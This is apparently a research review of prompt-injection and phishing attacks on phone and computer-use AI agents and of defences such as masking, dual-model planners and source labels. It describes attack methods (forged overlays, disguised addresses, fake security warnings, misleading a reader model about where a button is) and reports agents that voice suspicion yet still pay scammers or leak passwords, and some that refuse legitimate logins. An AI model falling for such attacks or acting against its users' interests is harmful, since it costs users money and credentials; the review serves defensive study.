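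Assistants built into phones did better in an earlier comparison. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) covers nine phone agents, four of them built into the phone's system. Neither malicious instructions nor forged interface elements affected the built-in four. The malicious instructions worked on each of the other five agents in five to nine of every ten attempts.

The paper's explanation is that the built-in agents probably followed fixed rules more and relied less on a language model's reasoning. If so, they were safer partly because they did less, and that safety may not extend to newer assistants such as Gemini, which now operates other companies' apps from the screen.

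Low attack rates can be misleading for another reason. Several tests put hostile content at one fixed point in a task. *GhostEI-Bench*, for example, does this with deceptive overlays and false notifications in working Android apps. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent may take a different route through the app and never reach that point. The test then counts the agent as safe, although it faced no attack.

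Their own system tracks the route an agent takes, then places hostile content along it. They prepared 83 cases in 12 apps, using either ordinary text, such as an email, or a false message box inside an app. On three types of agent, this hostile content succeeded more often than content people wrote in advance. In a fixed test, an agent that paid the invoice correctly might never have scrolled down to the comment.

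## Can a model make use of an address bar or a security warning?

Suppose the chat app opens the invoice in a Custom Tab, so the browser's toolbar shows the supplier's domain name. This helps the user only if the domain name reaches the model. The model must also connect it to the right layer, because the domain name shows which site sent the page but not who wrote the comment or drew the notification. Finally, the model must act on it, for example by refusing to pay if the domain is wrong.

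The same steps apply to a security warning, which a web page can imitate.

Most published tests count how often an agent gave away a password or paid a fraudster. A failure at any of the three steps adds to that count, so the count alone doesn't show which step failed. The most useful tests are therefore the ones that changed the agent's input or recorded what it wrote before acting.

### Does the address reach the model?

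An agent that works from screenshots receives the address as small text in an image. The model has to find it, read it correctly and determine whether the browser or the page drew it. The agent's software can instead get the address from the browser and pass it to the model as text in a separate field.

A separate address field is much better than an address bar in a screenshot. It can include the end of a long host name that a narrow toolbar would cut off, and a page can't forge it by drawing a false address bar. Ordinary software can also check the address against a list without relying on the model's judgement. In a WebView, though, the host app may have chosen the address in that field.

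Screenshots can also lose detail before they reach the model. *GUI-Lens* (2026), a study of how models locate items on a screen, used a service that shrank images sent to Claude Opus 4.7 if they were longer than 2,000 pixels on either side. Some phone screenshots are taller than that. Most text would stay readable after such a small reduction, but the model could misread a false domain that differs from the real one by a single letter.

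The three largest tests of addresses all gave them to the model as text. A phone agent may have only an image of the screen, so these results are probably close to the best it could achieve.

Even when a model receives the address as text, it may make little use of it. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on six recent models against rebuilt copies of 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones. Each agent received a screenshot, a list of page elements and the address. Depending on the model, agents took the step the scammer wanted, such as making a payment, on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. When the researchers hid the address from three of the models, that share rose by only two percentage points. Of the responses that warned about a site, 3.2% cited the address alone.

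This doesn't prove that models ignore addresses. The researchers designed every scam site to show other evidence of fraud before the final step, such as a fee for releasing a prize, so an agent could often recognize the scam without the address. With an exact copy of the supplier's invoice, the address might be the only evidence.

### Can models interpret an address?

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests addresses alone. It takes the domains of real malicious sites and adds misleading words before the domain name, in the path after it or in the parameters at the end. Some additions imitate a well-known site's address, while others describe the site as something harmless, such as a popular delivery service. The 61,845 addresses cover ten situations, such as tracking a parcel, and seven kinds of malicious site.

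The agent received each address as text, with a warning about possible attacks, and decided whether to accept it. The 12 models ranged from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the disguised addresses. On average, they accepted about 72% of addresses containing harmless descriptions and 61% of those imitating known sites. This suggests that the models partly treated the address as a truthful description of the site.

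The percentages overstate how often an average disguise would work, because when a set of disguises succeeded 10% of the time or less with a particular model, the researchers rewrote the set to make it more effective. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, accepted none of the original parcel-tracking addresses but 34% of the rewritten ones. The study is better evidence that a persistent attacker can find a disguise that works. All 12 models are also old by late-2026 standards.

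Kong and colleagues also built a detector called URLGuard by training a small Llama 2 model on 280 labelled addresses, half of them legitimate. They tested it in nine situations that were not in its training data. Without this training, the model accepted at least 94% of the disguised addresses in each situation. URLGuard accepted 14% or less in seven of them, but 61% for music recommendations and 70% for weather information. These scores cover only malicious addresses, so they don't show how often URLGuard rejects legitimate ones. A detector given only the address also can't determine which company the user meant to pay.

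For *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) invented 15 services, gave agents a fictional user's account details, and asked them to sign in at a link. The agents received the address, the page's text and its form fields. Each phishing case had a matching legitimate one. Across seven models, agents gave account details to the wrong destination in 20% to 77% of phishing cases. They failed to submit the form in at most 14% of legitimate cases, so they could do the task but often didn't recognise when to refuse.

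The table shows how often agents gave away details when each sign of trouble was present.

| Sign of trouble | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct host name, unencrypted connection | 88% | 91% | 88% | 81–94% |
| Wrong ending to the domain | 34% | 44% | 44% | 34–75% |
| One-letter misspelling | 6% | 9% | 44% | 6–75% |
| Service's name placed before an unrelated domain | 9% | 22% | 41% | 9–81% |
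| Number in place of a domain name | 6% | 34% | 44% | 6–94% |
| Page and host name belong to different services | 16% | 25% | 41% | 16–81% |
| Look-alike characters | 0% | 16% | 44% | 0–56% |
| Certificate warning before the login form | 0% | 9% | 50% | 0–81% |

Nearly every model missed the unencrypted connection. Agents saw that the host name was right but overlooked the "http" in front of it. Without encryption, anyone who controls the network can read the password. Even telling agents to compare the domain with the official one did not solve this, because the domain matched.

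That instruction did help with the other signs. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied it along with the official domain, the overall leak rate fell from 72% to 22% for GPT-5-mini and from 47% to 12% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both models also completed more legitimate logins. The leak rate for Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, fell only from 84% to 72%, and the model refused more legitimate requests.

The models could hardly have avoided some of the earlier failures. The services were fictional, so an agent that wasn't given the official domain could not look up or recall which ending was correct. A real agent has the same difficulty with a small supplier it has never dealt with. The toolbar shows where the page came from, but the agent also needs the supplier's correct domain from a trusted source, such as a saved contact or an invoice the user has already paid.

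Both of these recent benchmarks tested GPT-5.6 Luna. It gave away details in about half of CredLeakBench's phishing cases but fell for only 6% of the credential phishing sites in *ScamWorld*. The set-ups differ in several ways, including the request to sign in, so we can't be sure what caused the gap. But it is what we would expect if models recognise suspicious page content more easily than a suspicious address.

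### Can models tell who issued a warning?

An agent should usually obey a browser's certificate warning and distrust a copy of one inside a page. CredLeakBench tests whether models obey the warning, but not whether they can spot a fake one. Its simulator showed the warning as a page before the login form. The rate at which models continued past it and gave away login details ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 81% for Llama 3.1.

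*ClawTrap* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) describes software that altered web pages on their way to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one demonstration, the user asked what was on Google's home page. The agent received the genuine page with an urgent security warning that the software had added on top in a frame.

GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 identified the warning as out of place and suggested causes such as a browser extension or somebody intercepting the connection. GPT-5-nano described the page's title, language and scripts without treating the warning as a problem.

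In the other demonstration, Zhao and Cui replaced the BBC's home page with invented news. GPT-5-mini summarised the invented headlines as if they were real. GPT-5.4 detected that the page was not the normal BBC home page, flagged possible interception and proposed checking the BBC's news feed instead.

These examples show that some models can tell, without a label, that part of a page came from an outside party. The address could not have helped them, because the agent had requested the right site both times. The models probably relied on knowing what Google and the BBC normally look like, and they would not know this about a small supplier's invoice. Zhao and Cui also reported individual cases, not success rates. And because the user had only asked for a description, the agent could point out the oddity without abandoning its task.

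Agents did much worse when a false message offered a way to continue. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 web pages and added a pop-up that presented signing in as necessary. They gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information on the page. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, agents clicked through to the false login page in 93% of cases on average and entered private details in 86%.

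Each of the 80 pages worked at least once within nine attempts on each model. Warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions reduced the leaks but did not stop them. The pages' success rate against GPT-4o also varied with the software around the model, from 68% to 89% across three agent designs.

An agent that connected the pop-up to its author would have asked why a stranger's page needed the user's password for a task that didn't require an account. But the researchers didn't record which signs the agents noticed, only what they did, so we can't tell from the 86% figure whether the agents never saw a useful sign, misread it or disregarded it.

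### When an agent notices and carries on

Recognising a problem doesn't help if the agent then completes the form. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) studied this with the Scammer4U benchmark, which has 91 fake sites and ten benign ones for comparison. They gave agents a fictional user's personal details, including a payment card, a password and a US social security number. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout.

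With no advice about privacy, the agents gave the fake sites critical data in 73% of sessions. The strictest instructions told them to stop before submitting anything and consider whether the site was safe. This lowered the figure to 49%, though Llama 4 Scout's rate fell only from 82% to 77%.

Even under those instructions, agents gave up critical data in 35.9% of the sessions where they voiced suspicion and 66.1% of those where they didn't. Suspicion may not have caused this whole difference, because agents may have voiced it mainly on the sites that were easiest to refuse. Suspicion could also come too late, as in one session where Llama 4 Scout called the site a likely scam after it had already submitted the social security number and card details.

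None of the agents leaked data on the ten benign sites, which Roy and colleagues take as proof that the agents did not simply fill in every form. This is slightly odd reassurance, because those sites had legitimate reasons to ask for the same information and a useful agent would sometimes have to provide it.

The four models were small or already old by late 2026, but the newer models in *ScamWorld* behaved similarly. In 45% of the runs where a scam succeeded, the agent had named a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a deposit to a private landlord and then paid it, even though the site stated that the money would not count towards the rent.

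When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. The direct question may have prompted a closer look, so the models had not necessarily recognised the same risks during the task. But the result does show that a lack of knowledge was seldom the main reason they were deceived.

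Agents that carried on despite a concern most often cited the user's request as their reason. This is a serious problem for the invoice, because the user did ask the agent to pay it, and the agent could treat that request as approval for an unexpected fee or a new account number. Scams that asked for a payment succeeded in 28% of runs, compared with 2% for those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet.

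Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites might be scams and asking the agent to check before paying. Across the three models tested with this warning, the success rate of scams fell by 24 percentage points, while the completion rate for tasks on legitimate sites fell by only three. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

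Caution had a bigger drawback in CredLeakBench. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check the address first, its leak rate fell from 60% to 9%, but it failed to complete 47% of legitimate logins, up from none. The difference may be because the agent had no official domains to compare the address with, so it refused logins it couldn't verify.

Refusing may also leave the user's real problem unsolved. For example, an agent that rejects a false invoice protects the user's money, but the supplier still hasn't been paid. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with phishing emails about tasks that really were outstanding, where the agent could find the genuine site's address in the user's records. The models signed in at the genuine site without leaking anything in 0% to 28% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked anything, but it never signed in at the genuine site either.

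An early test of a product suggests that the same agent can act differently on the same evidence. In *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet refused in some runs and asked the user to complete the purchase in others. In at least one run, it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking.

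Guardio also sent Comet a fake Wells Fargo email from an unrelated address. Comet opened the link, treated a real phishing page as the bank's login page and helped the user fill in the form. The user never had a reason to look at the sender or the domain. Guardio sells protection against such scams and gave no success rates. Comet may also have changed a good deal since 2025. Still, the varying results in the shop are a reason to distrust any test that runs each case only once.

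### Marking text by its source

If models struggle to work out who wrote what, the software around them could mark it. The simplest way is to put written markers around text from a web page. But an attacker can include the same markers in the page, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), and the model then receives identical representations of the real and forged markers. The position of the text doesn't guarantee its source either, because it shows only where a word appears in the input.

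A stronger method builds the mark into the model. Language models turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. ASIDE, a 2025 method that the same paper describes, gives instructions and data different embeddings from the model's first layer onwards. The words on a page can't change which kind of embedding they get. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a related design, with a two-stage training process for adding source information to existing models.

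This would help an agent distinguish the user's request from the invoice. But ASIDE has only two categories, so it would not distinguish the supplier's total from the customer's comment, which are both data. Marking text also requires knowing its source, which a screenshot does not record.

### Training models to rank sources

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions to follow when they conflict. A typical ranking puts the system's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally any instructions in tool results, which include web pages.

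In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on examples of such conflicts, generating new attacks during training. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, so it does not show how the model would cope with an attacker who adapted.

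*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models trained to rank instructions by source did not reliably follow that ranking. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which two sources set conflicting goals. Adding such cases improved two small models on tasks they had not seen in training.

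Better training of this kind should make an agent less likely to obey a command in an advertisement, but it does much less to help the agent decide whom to believe. Even the five-level ranking in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts all data and tool outputs on the lowest level. If the whole screen arrives as a tool's output, text from the chat app, the supplier, the advertiser and the customer all has the same rank. And a comment with a false account number may contain no instruction for the agent to reject.

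### Telling the model who supplied each region

The most direct test would be to tell a model the origin of each region of a mixed screen and measure whether its decisions improve. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest systems collect similar information but don't rely on the model to interpret it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) labels regions as trusted or untrusted and hides the untrusted ones. In *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), Iqbal records which party created or changed each element of a page, but gives the record only to the software that checks the agent's actions. Iqbal's reason for this is that an attacker's text might persuade the model to do anything, whatever else the model knows.

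That assumption is sensible for designing a defence, but it leaves open how much labels would help. The CredLeakBench results with official domains are mildly encouraging, because most of the models made good use of one reliable fact about a whole page. On a screen with six layers, they would have to use several such facts without mixing them up.

The labels would also have to be accurate, and a browser's usual records are not accurate enough. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site, mostly because third-party scripts had inserted them directly into the site's page. Labels based on those records would wrongly attribute much of the advertising on the supplier's invoice to the supplier.

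## Can software mark what is trusted before the model sees it?

Iqbal gave his labels only to the software around the model. Other researchers have gone further and used labels to decide what the model may see. On the invoice page, the model that chooses the agent's actions would see the supplier's headings and buttons, with a grey box in place of the customer's comment.

### A planner and an isolated reader

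The basic design uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but it can view only trusted content. The isolated reader can view the rest of the screen but cannot act. When the planner needs information from an area hidden from it, it sends the reader a query that specifies the type of answer, such as a number or a date. Software between the two models rejects any other type.

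Suppose the user wants to know how many stars the customer gave the supplier. The planner specifies that the answer must be a whole number from one to five. If the comment contains an instruction to send money to a stranger, it may completely fool the reader, but the reader can still return only a number in that range, so the worst result is a wrong number.

Researchers call an attack that changes the agent's steps a control-flow attack, and one that corrupts a value used in those steps a data-flow attack. Hiding untrusted content works well against control-flow attacks but less well against data-flow attacks, which are the bigger danger for an invoice. The design therefore also needs endorsement, a controlled step that accepts an untrusted value for a trusted use. The systems below differ greatly in what that step checks.

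*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* traces the idea to a 1977 report by Ken Biba of the MITRE Corporation. Under Biba's integrity rule, a trusted process may not read less trusted data. An agent that can make payments breaks this rule when it reads a stranger's comment. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models, which he called the dual-LLM pattern. Two later systems, CaMeL and FIDES, developed this pattern for agents that work through defined tools.

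Labelling is fairly easy when an agent acts through defined tools. A command to send an email has separate fields for the recipient, subject and text, so software can label and check each one. A tap on a screen has only coordinates, and the same tap might pay an invoice or open an advertisement, depending on what is displayed there. Somebody has to decide which parts of the screen are trusted before the two-model design can work on it.

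### Who supplies the labels?

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this decision by treating the whole screen as untrusted. The planner never sees the screen and writes a complete program from the user's request alone, with branches for the situations the agent might meet. The reader then looks at the screen and reports which situation applies and where the buttons are.

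This requires a lot of foresight. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that a given run never used. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance on the OSWorld test, but this count is generous. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 57% at least once in five attempts and 28% in a single attempt.

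A stranger cannot add a step to such a plan but can still influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. Plans commonly include a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement. Comparing the picture with the DOM stopped only some versions of the attack, and checks by other models either missed attacks or disrupted ordinary tasks. Choudhary and colleagues later misled the reader about where a button was. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted one forum post although its plan was still to upvote another.

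*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the planner see the trusted part of a web page. It relies on the site's owner to mark anything the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements, and software then replaces each marked element with a named placeholder. When the researchers marked up GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit themselves, they needed only 15 to 30 rules per site.

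The reader can answer with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from the planner's list. On ten websites built for the study, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some tasks on GitLab, a site for sharing code, needed free-text answers, such as a contributor's name. The user had to approve these answers before the planner could see them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* objects that people who receive many approval requests start to approve them without looking.

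In a small test with hostile instructions on GitLab, 17% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without masking and none succeeded with it. When the researchers deliberately marked one hostile element as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded. The protection therefore depends on labelling every element correctly.

Restricting the type of answer does little against false values. A false account number is still a number, so it would pass the check. Even a yes or no can mislead the agent. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent looks for the user's project by asking whether each hidden name is the right one, so a single false yes sends it to somebody else's project.

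*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without help from the site's owner. Elements on a web page sit inside other elements, and an outer one often has a name that suggests who wrote its contents, such as "Customer Reviews". A model works from the outer elements inwards and decides who wrote each one before it sees what is inside. Once the model has identified the reviews section, everything inside gets the same label. No element can be more trusted than the one that contains it, so the text of a comment cannot raise the comment's trust level.

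Prismata recognises four sources of content: the site's developer, its users, businesses it hosts (such as marketplace sellers) and outside parties such as advertisers. It also checks whether the user's task needs each button. An agent ordering a bow tie, for example, has no reason to reset a password. Prismata removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only.

The method fails if a stranger's text surrounds a button and nothing further out reveals the text's source. Villa and colleagues looked for this in about 90,400 pieces of third-party content. Only 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 0.1% had such an element with no earlier clue to the content's source. Language models identified the content and the clues, so these figures are estimates.

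On WebArena, a benchmark of working websites that run on the testers' own computers, three kinds of hostile pop-up fooled an agent running GPT-5.4-mini 85.5% of the time on average without Prismata and 0.7% with it. With no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. Prismata works only with text, so it would not protect an agent that reads screenshots.

Prismata also lets the agent read untrusted text when the task requires it. Making a comment read-only stops the agent from clicking inside it, but the agent may still believe false claims in it. Villa and colleagues exclude such cases, which they regard as a problem for the site's moderators. It is reasonable to leave fake product reviews to moderators, but a false account number is too harmful to leave to them.

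Two systems from October 2026, SA-CUA and Secure-CUA, combine parts of these designs. The table compares all five.

| System | Who decides what is trusted | What the planner sees | How the agent can use a hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use | Nobody; the whole screen is untrusted | Nothing on the screen | In a plan written before the task starts |
| Untrusted content masking | The site's owner, or a model that studies the page's structure | The page without its untrusted parts | As a restricted answer; free text needs the user's approval |
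| Prismata | A model that works inwards through the page | Trusted content, and untrusted content that the task needs | The agent reads it directly |
| SA-CUA | Rules that a model writes; the user lists trusted sites and contacts | Only what the rules uncover | After it matches an independent source |
| Secure-CUA | Rules that people write for each site | The page without its untrusted parts | Only as a short program has already specified |

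### How SA-CUA uncovers a screen

Untrusted content masking starts with a visible page and hides parts of it, so a missing rule can leave a stranger's text in view. SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, starts with everything hidden and uncovers only what it has a reason to trust. A missing rule then makes the agent less useful but not less safe. SA-CUA uses the accessibility tree, so it can cover desktop programs as well as web pages. It works as follows:

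1. A model receives the tree with each piece of text replaced by its length. From the types and names of the elements, it proposes rules for what to trust, such as a site's navigation bar.
2. In a final check, a model reads the text that each rule would uncover. It can delete rules but not add any, so hostile text at this stage cannot gain trust for itself.
3. While the agent works, software selects the rules for the page's address and uncovers the matching parts of the screenshot. Browser toolbars and program menus are always visible.
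4. The planner chooses an action from this picture. The software refuses clicks in hidden areas, and it refuses typing when the selected text field is hidden.

The rules are meant to exclude anything that someone other than the site's operator can change. Even the time of a forum post is untrusted, because its author chose when to post. The software makes an exception for text that fits a narrow pattern, such as a price or date, because such text is too short to contain an instruction.

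This exception is a weakness for invoices, because a price can be wrong even if it can't contain instructions. In tests on web pages with rules written by the model Qwen3.8-27B, the planner could see about 60% of such short untrusted values with the exception on and 7% with it off.

Other hidden values need endorsement before the agent can act on them. In the researchers' example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The reader extracts it, but the planner receives only a reference and can't yet see the name.

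To check a package name, SA-CUA either has a model that has not seen the name answer the user's question from its own knowledge, or has the planner write a short list of packages it would accept. It cannot safely show the name to another model and ask whether it is right, because a malicious name could include an argument for choosing it. Ordinary software compares the name with the model's answer or the planner's list. If it matches, the name becomes trusted and the agent can install the package. Without a match, an attacker may have stopped the task but has not chosen what to install.

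Finding the name in Python's public package index would not be enough, because anyone can add a package there. SA-CUA can check an email address against the user's contact book, and other facts against a website on an approved list. The value being checked must not influence the answer it is compared with.

For the invoice, the equivalent check would compare the account number with a saved payee or an earlier invoice the user had paid. With a new supplier, there may be nothing to compare it with, in which case the payment would stop. Before it starts, SA-CUA also sends back requests that are too vague to check, such as a request to follow whatever instructions are on the screen. A bare request to "pay this invoice" might well be too vague.

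### How well did SA-CUA do?

The researchers compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with their own version of CaMeL for computer use. The main comparison used 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that puts hostile content in the websites an agent uses. The researchers also wrote 78 tasks in which an attacker replaced a value the agent needed, such as an email address. The results below used Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

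| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeamCUA tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| RedTeamCUA tasks where an attack succeeded in any of three runs | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| False-value tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| False-value tasks where an attack succeeded in any of three runs | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| OSWorld tasks completed, with no attacks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
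| Tasks from the content-masking study completed, with no attacks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA was clearly more useful than CaMeL and resisted these attacks equally well. But the researchers developed SA-CUA's endorsement checks with their own test tasks in mind, which probably helped it in the first four rows. On the tasks they took unchanged from other studies, SA-CUA completed only a little over half as many as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks required the agent to act on information that SA-CUA could not verify.

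In a separate test of the labels, the researchers labelled 160 screens by hand, 115 of them web pages. With Qwen3.8-27B writing the rules, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible. On the web pages, untrusted content masking left 44.1% of that text visible.

That comparison is weaker evidence against content masking than it looks, because it tested the version in which a model infers the labels. In the main version, the site's owner supplies them. Nikolić and colleagues also tested inferred labels, and reported missing at most 8.5% of untrusted element groups on three sites. Their test used a different model, different pages and a narrower definition of untrusted content than the comparison did, and it counted groups of similar elements instead of individual items. Still, the comparison's 44.1% figure is a good reason not to rely on inferred labels for a payment.

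SA-CUA's caution led it to hide 76.9% of the trusted items on the same web pages, compared with 5.2% for content masking. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the rules, SA-CUA hid 56.3%. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent, and cost about four times as much when the software could reuse earlier work.

Some strong models may need this protection less. The researchers tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude's computer-use service without masking. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Two of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's. Ten cases are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, but the results suggest that masking is useful to users of the strongest models mainly as protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

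### How Secure-CUA fixes each step in advance

Secure-CUA, by Choudhary and colleagues, protects both stages of an agent's turn: choosing an action and finding the right place on the screen. They call the requirement for the first stage generation integrity and write it as:

$$a_t = f_t^{\mathrm{act}}\left(o_t^{T},\; f_t^{\mathrm{end}}(o_t^{U})\right)$$

Here $o_t^{T}$ is the trusted part of the screen at step $t$ and $o_t^{U}$ is the untrusted part. The function $f_t^{\mathrm{end}}$ extracts particular values from the untrusted part, and $f_t^{\mathrm{act}}$ determines how they may affect the action, $a_t$. The planner must fix both functions before the reader processes any untrusted content. In the example of the customer review, $f_t^{\mathrm{end}}$ returns the review's text and $f_t^{\mathrm{act}}$ puts it in the description field. Nothing written in the review can change which field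 the text goes in.

Grounding integrity is the requirement for the second stage:

$$\mathrm{Target}\left[\mathrm{Ground}\left(a_t,(o_t^{T},o_t^{U})\right)\right] = d_t$$

The agent must click or type into $d_t$, the object the action was meant for, whatever the untrusted part of the screen contains. The attack on CaMeL's voting button broke this requirement because hostile text changed where the agent clicked, even though the plan named the correct button.

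Secure-CUA meets the two requirements by having the planner write a short program for each action:

1. Software covers the untrusted parts of the screen with numbered placeholders.
2. The planner sees this masked screen and writes the program. It states which placeholders to ask about, what kind of answer to expect and how the agent may use each answer.
3. Software checks the program and runs it, and the isolated reader answers its questions. A number or a yes may select one of the branches already in the program. Free text stays sealed, so the program can pass it on but the planner never reads it.
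4. A further model finds the target on the masked screen, without receiving the hidden values.
5. The software enters any sealed text in the chosen field and hides it in later screenshots.

On 400 WebArena tasks, Secure-CUA succeeded in 53.55% of runs, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL. Choudhary and colleagues ran every task five times with each of three models. Secure-CUA probably did better than CaMeL largely because its planner can look at the masked screen again before each action, whereas CaMeL's planner has to foresee the whole task.

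These runs show that masking can reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly, but they were all benign, so they did not test whether Secure-CUA resists attacks. For that, Choudhary and colleagues rely on a mathematical proof, which holds only if, among other conditions, the labels mark everything an attacker controls as untrusted. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand, from 18 for a forum to 123 for a shop's administration pages. An agent would not have such rules ready for an unfamiliar site.

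Some results were also far from the averages. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did 20.4 percentage points better than the unprotected agent on the shop's administration pages, but with Claude Opus 5 it did up to 13.4 points worse, depending on the site. Secure-CUA used only about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent but took about three times as long.

SA-CUA and Secure-CUA use the word "endorsement" for different checks. Secure-CUA limits where a value can go but doesn't check whether it is true. If it took a false account number from a hidden part of the page, it would enter that number in the right field. SA-CUA would try to confirm the number first. An agent that makes payments needs both checks.

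### What happens inside the chat app?

The researchers tested these five systems in desktop browsers and desktop programs, not in a phone app's in-app browser. The points below are therefore inferred from the researchers' stated assumptions, not from test results.

SA-CUA would work well at first. The invoice link is in a message from a contact, so the software would hide the link and refuse any tap on it until the software had endorsed it. If the user had listed the supplier's site as trusted, the agent could probably continue.

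SA-CUA trusts the address bar because no website can write in it, the user chose the first page, and the agent can follow only trusted links. That trust is less secure in a WebView, where the chat app draws any bar, which may show a false address or only a title that the page's author wrote. If SA-CUA treated this bar as part of the program's own interface, it would always leave the bar visible, and a stranger's title could reach the planner.

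The list of trusted sites has a similar problem. SA-CUA trusts content that only the site's operator can change. In a WebView, the chat app can change anything on the page with an injected script, so nothing there strictly qualifies. But SA-CUA's rules identify a trusted area by its name and its place in the accessibility tree, which stay the same if the chat app rewrites the text inside. The software would then uncover the altered total as if it were the supplier's own.

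If the chat app gave no address for the page, SA-CUA would probably keep the whole page hidden, because it does this in a browser when it can't find an address. That would be safe, but the agent couldn't pay the invoice.

The invoice screen is a problem for Secure-CUA because the screen has two developers, the chat company and the supplier. If the chat company is the trusted developer, the software would hide both the total and the customer's comment and give them the same untrusted label. If the supplier is the trusted developer, the software would treat any change the chat app makes to the page as the supplier's work. Trusting both does not help, because the planner would then accept whatever the chat app shows as the amount owed to the supplier.

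Secure-CUA's placeholders can record whether an element belongs to the page's own origin. This might help with the advertisement, but text that the chat app inserts into the supplier's page appears under the supplier's origin. If the chat app were dishonest, an attacker would control some of the content labelled as trusted, so the proof would still be valid but would not apply here.

A Custom Tab fits the assumptions of both systems much better, because the browser draws the address and the chat app can't add scripts to the page. The chat app may still be able to draw over the page, so the software would also need to know which app drew each part of the picture.

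### Why one trusted-or-untrusted label may not be enough

The chat app is a reasonable source for which contact sent a message, and the supplier is the right source for how much it is owed, but neither is a good source for the other fact. A label with only two values, trusted and untrusted, can't express this because anything marked trusted is trusted for every purpose.

Neither party is more trustworthy than the other in general, so adding more levels to a single scale wouldn't solve the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes labels as a lattice, an arrangement that dates back to Denning's work in 1976. A lattice can include two labels, such as "chat app" and "supplier", neither of which ranks above the other.

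One way to build such a label is to list every party that could have influenced a value. Let $I(v)$ be that list for a value $v$, and let $A(u)$ be the parties the user accepts for a particular use $u$. The agent may use the value only if:

$$I(v) \subseteq A(u)$$

Everyone on a value's list, meaning everyone who could have influenced it, must be acceptable for the intended use. Suppose the user trusts the phone's system and browser, and otherwise accepts only the supplier as a source for the amount due. In a Custom Tab, the invoice total's list is {supplier}, so the total passes. In a WebView, its list is {supplier, chat app}, so it fails unless the user also accepts the chat app for this purpose. The customer's comment fails in both cases because the customer is on its list.

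To follow this rule, the software only has to detect that the page is in a WebView and add the chat app to the list for everything on the page. It doesn't have to determine whether the chat app changed the total, which is often impossible. It would still need separate labels for the comment and the advertisement, from the supplier or from a system such as Prismata.

Of the five systems, Prismata's four sources come closest to this, but they describe a page in an ordinary browser. They don't include an app that displays someone else's site, so Prismata would probably attribute the chat app's changes to the site's developer.

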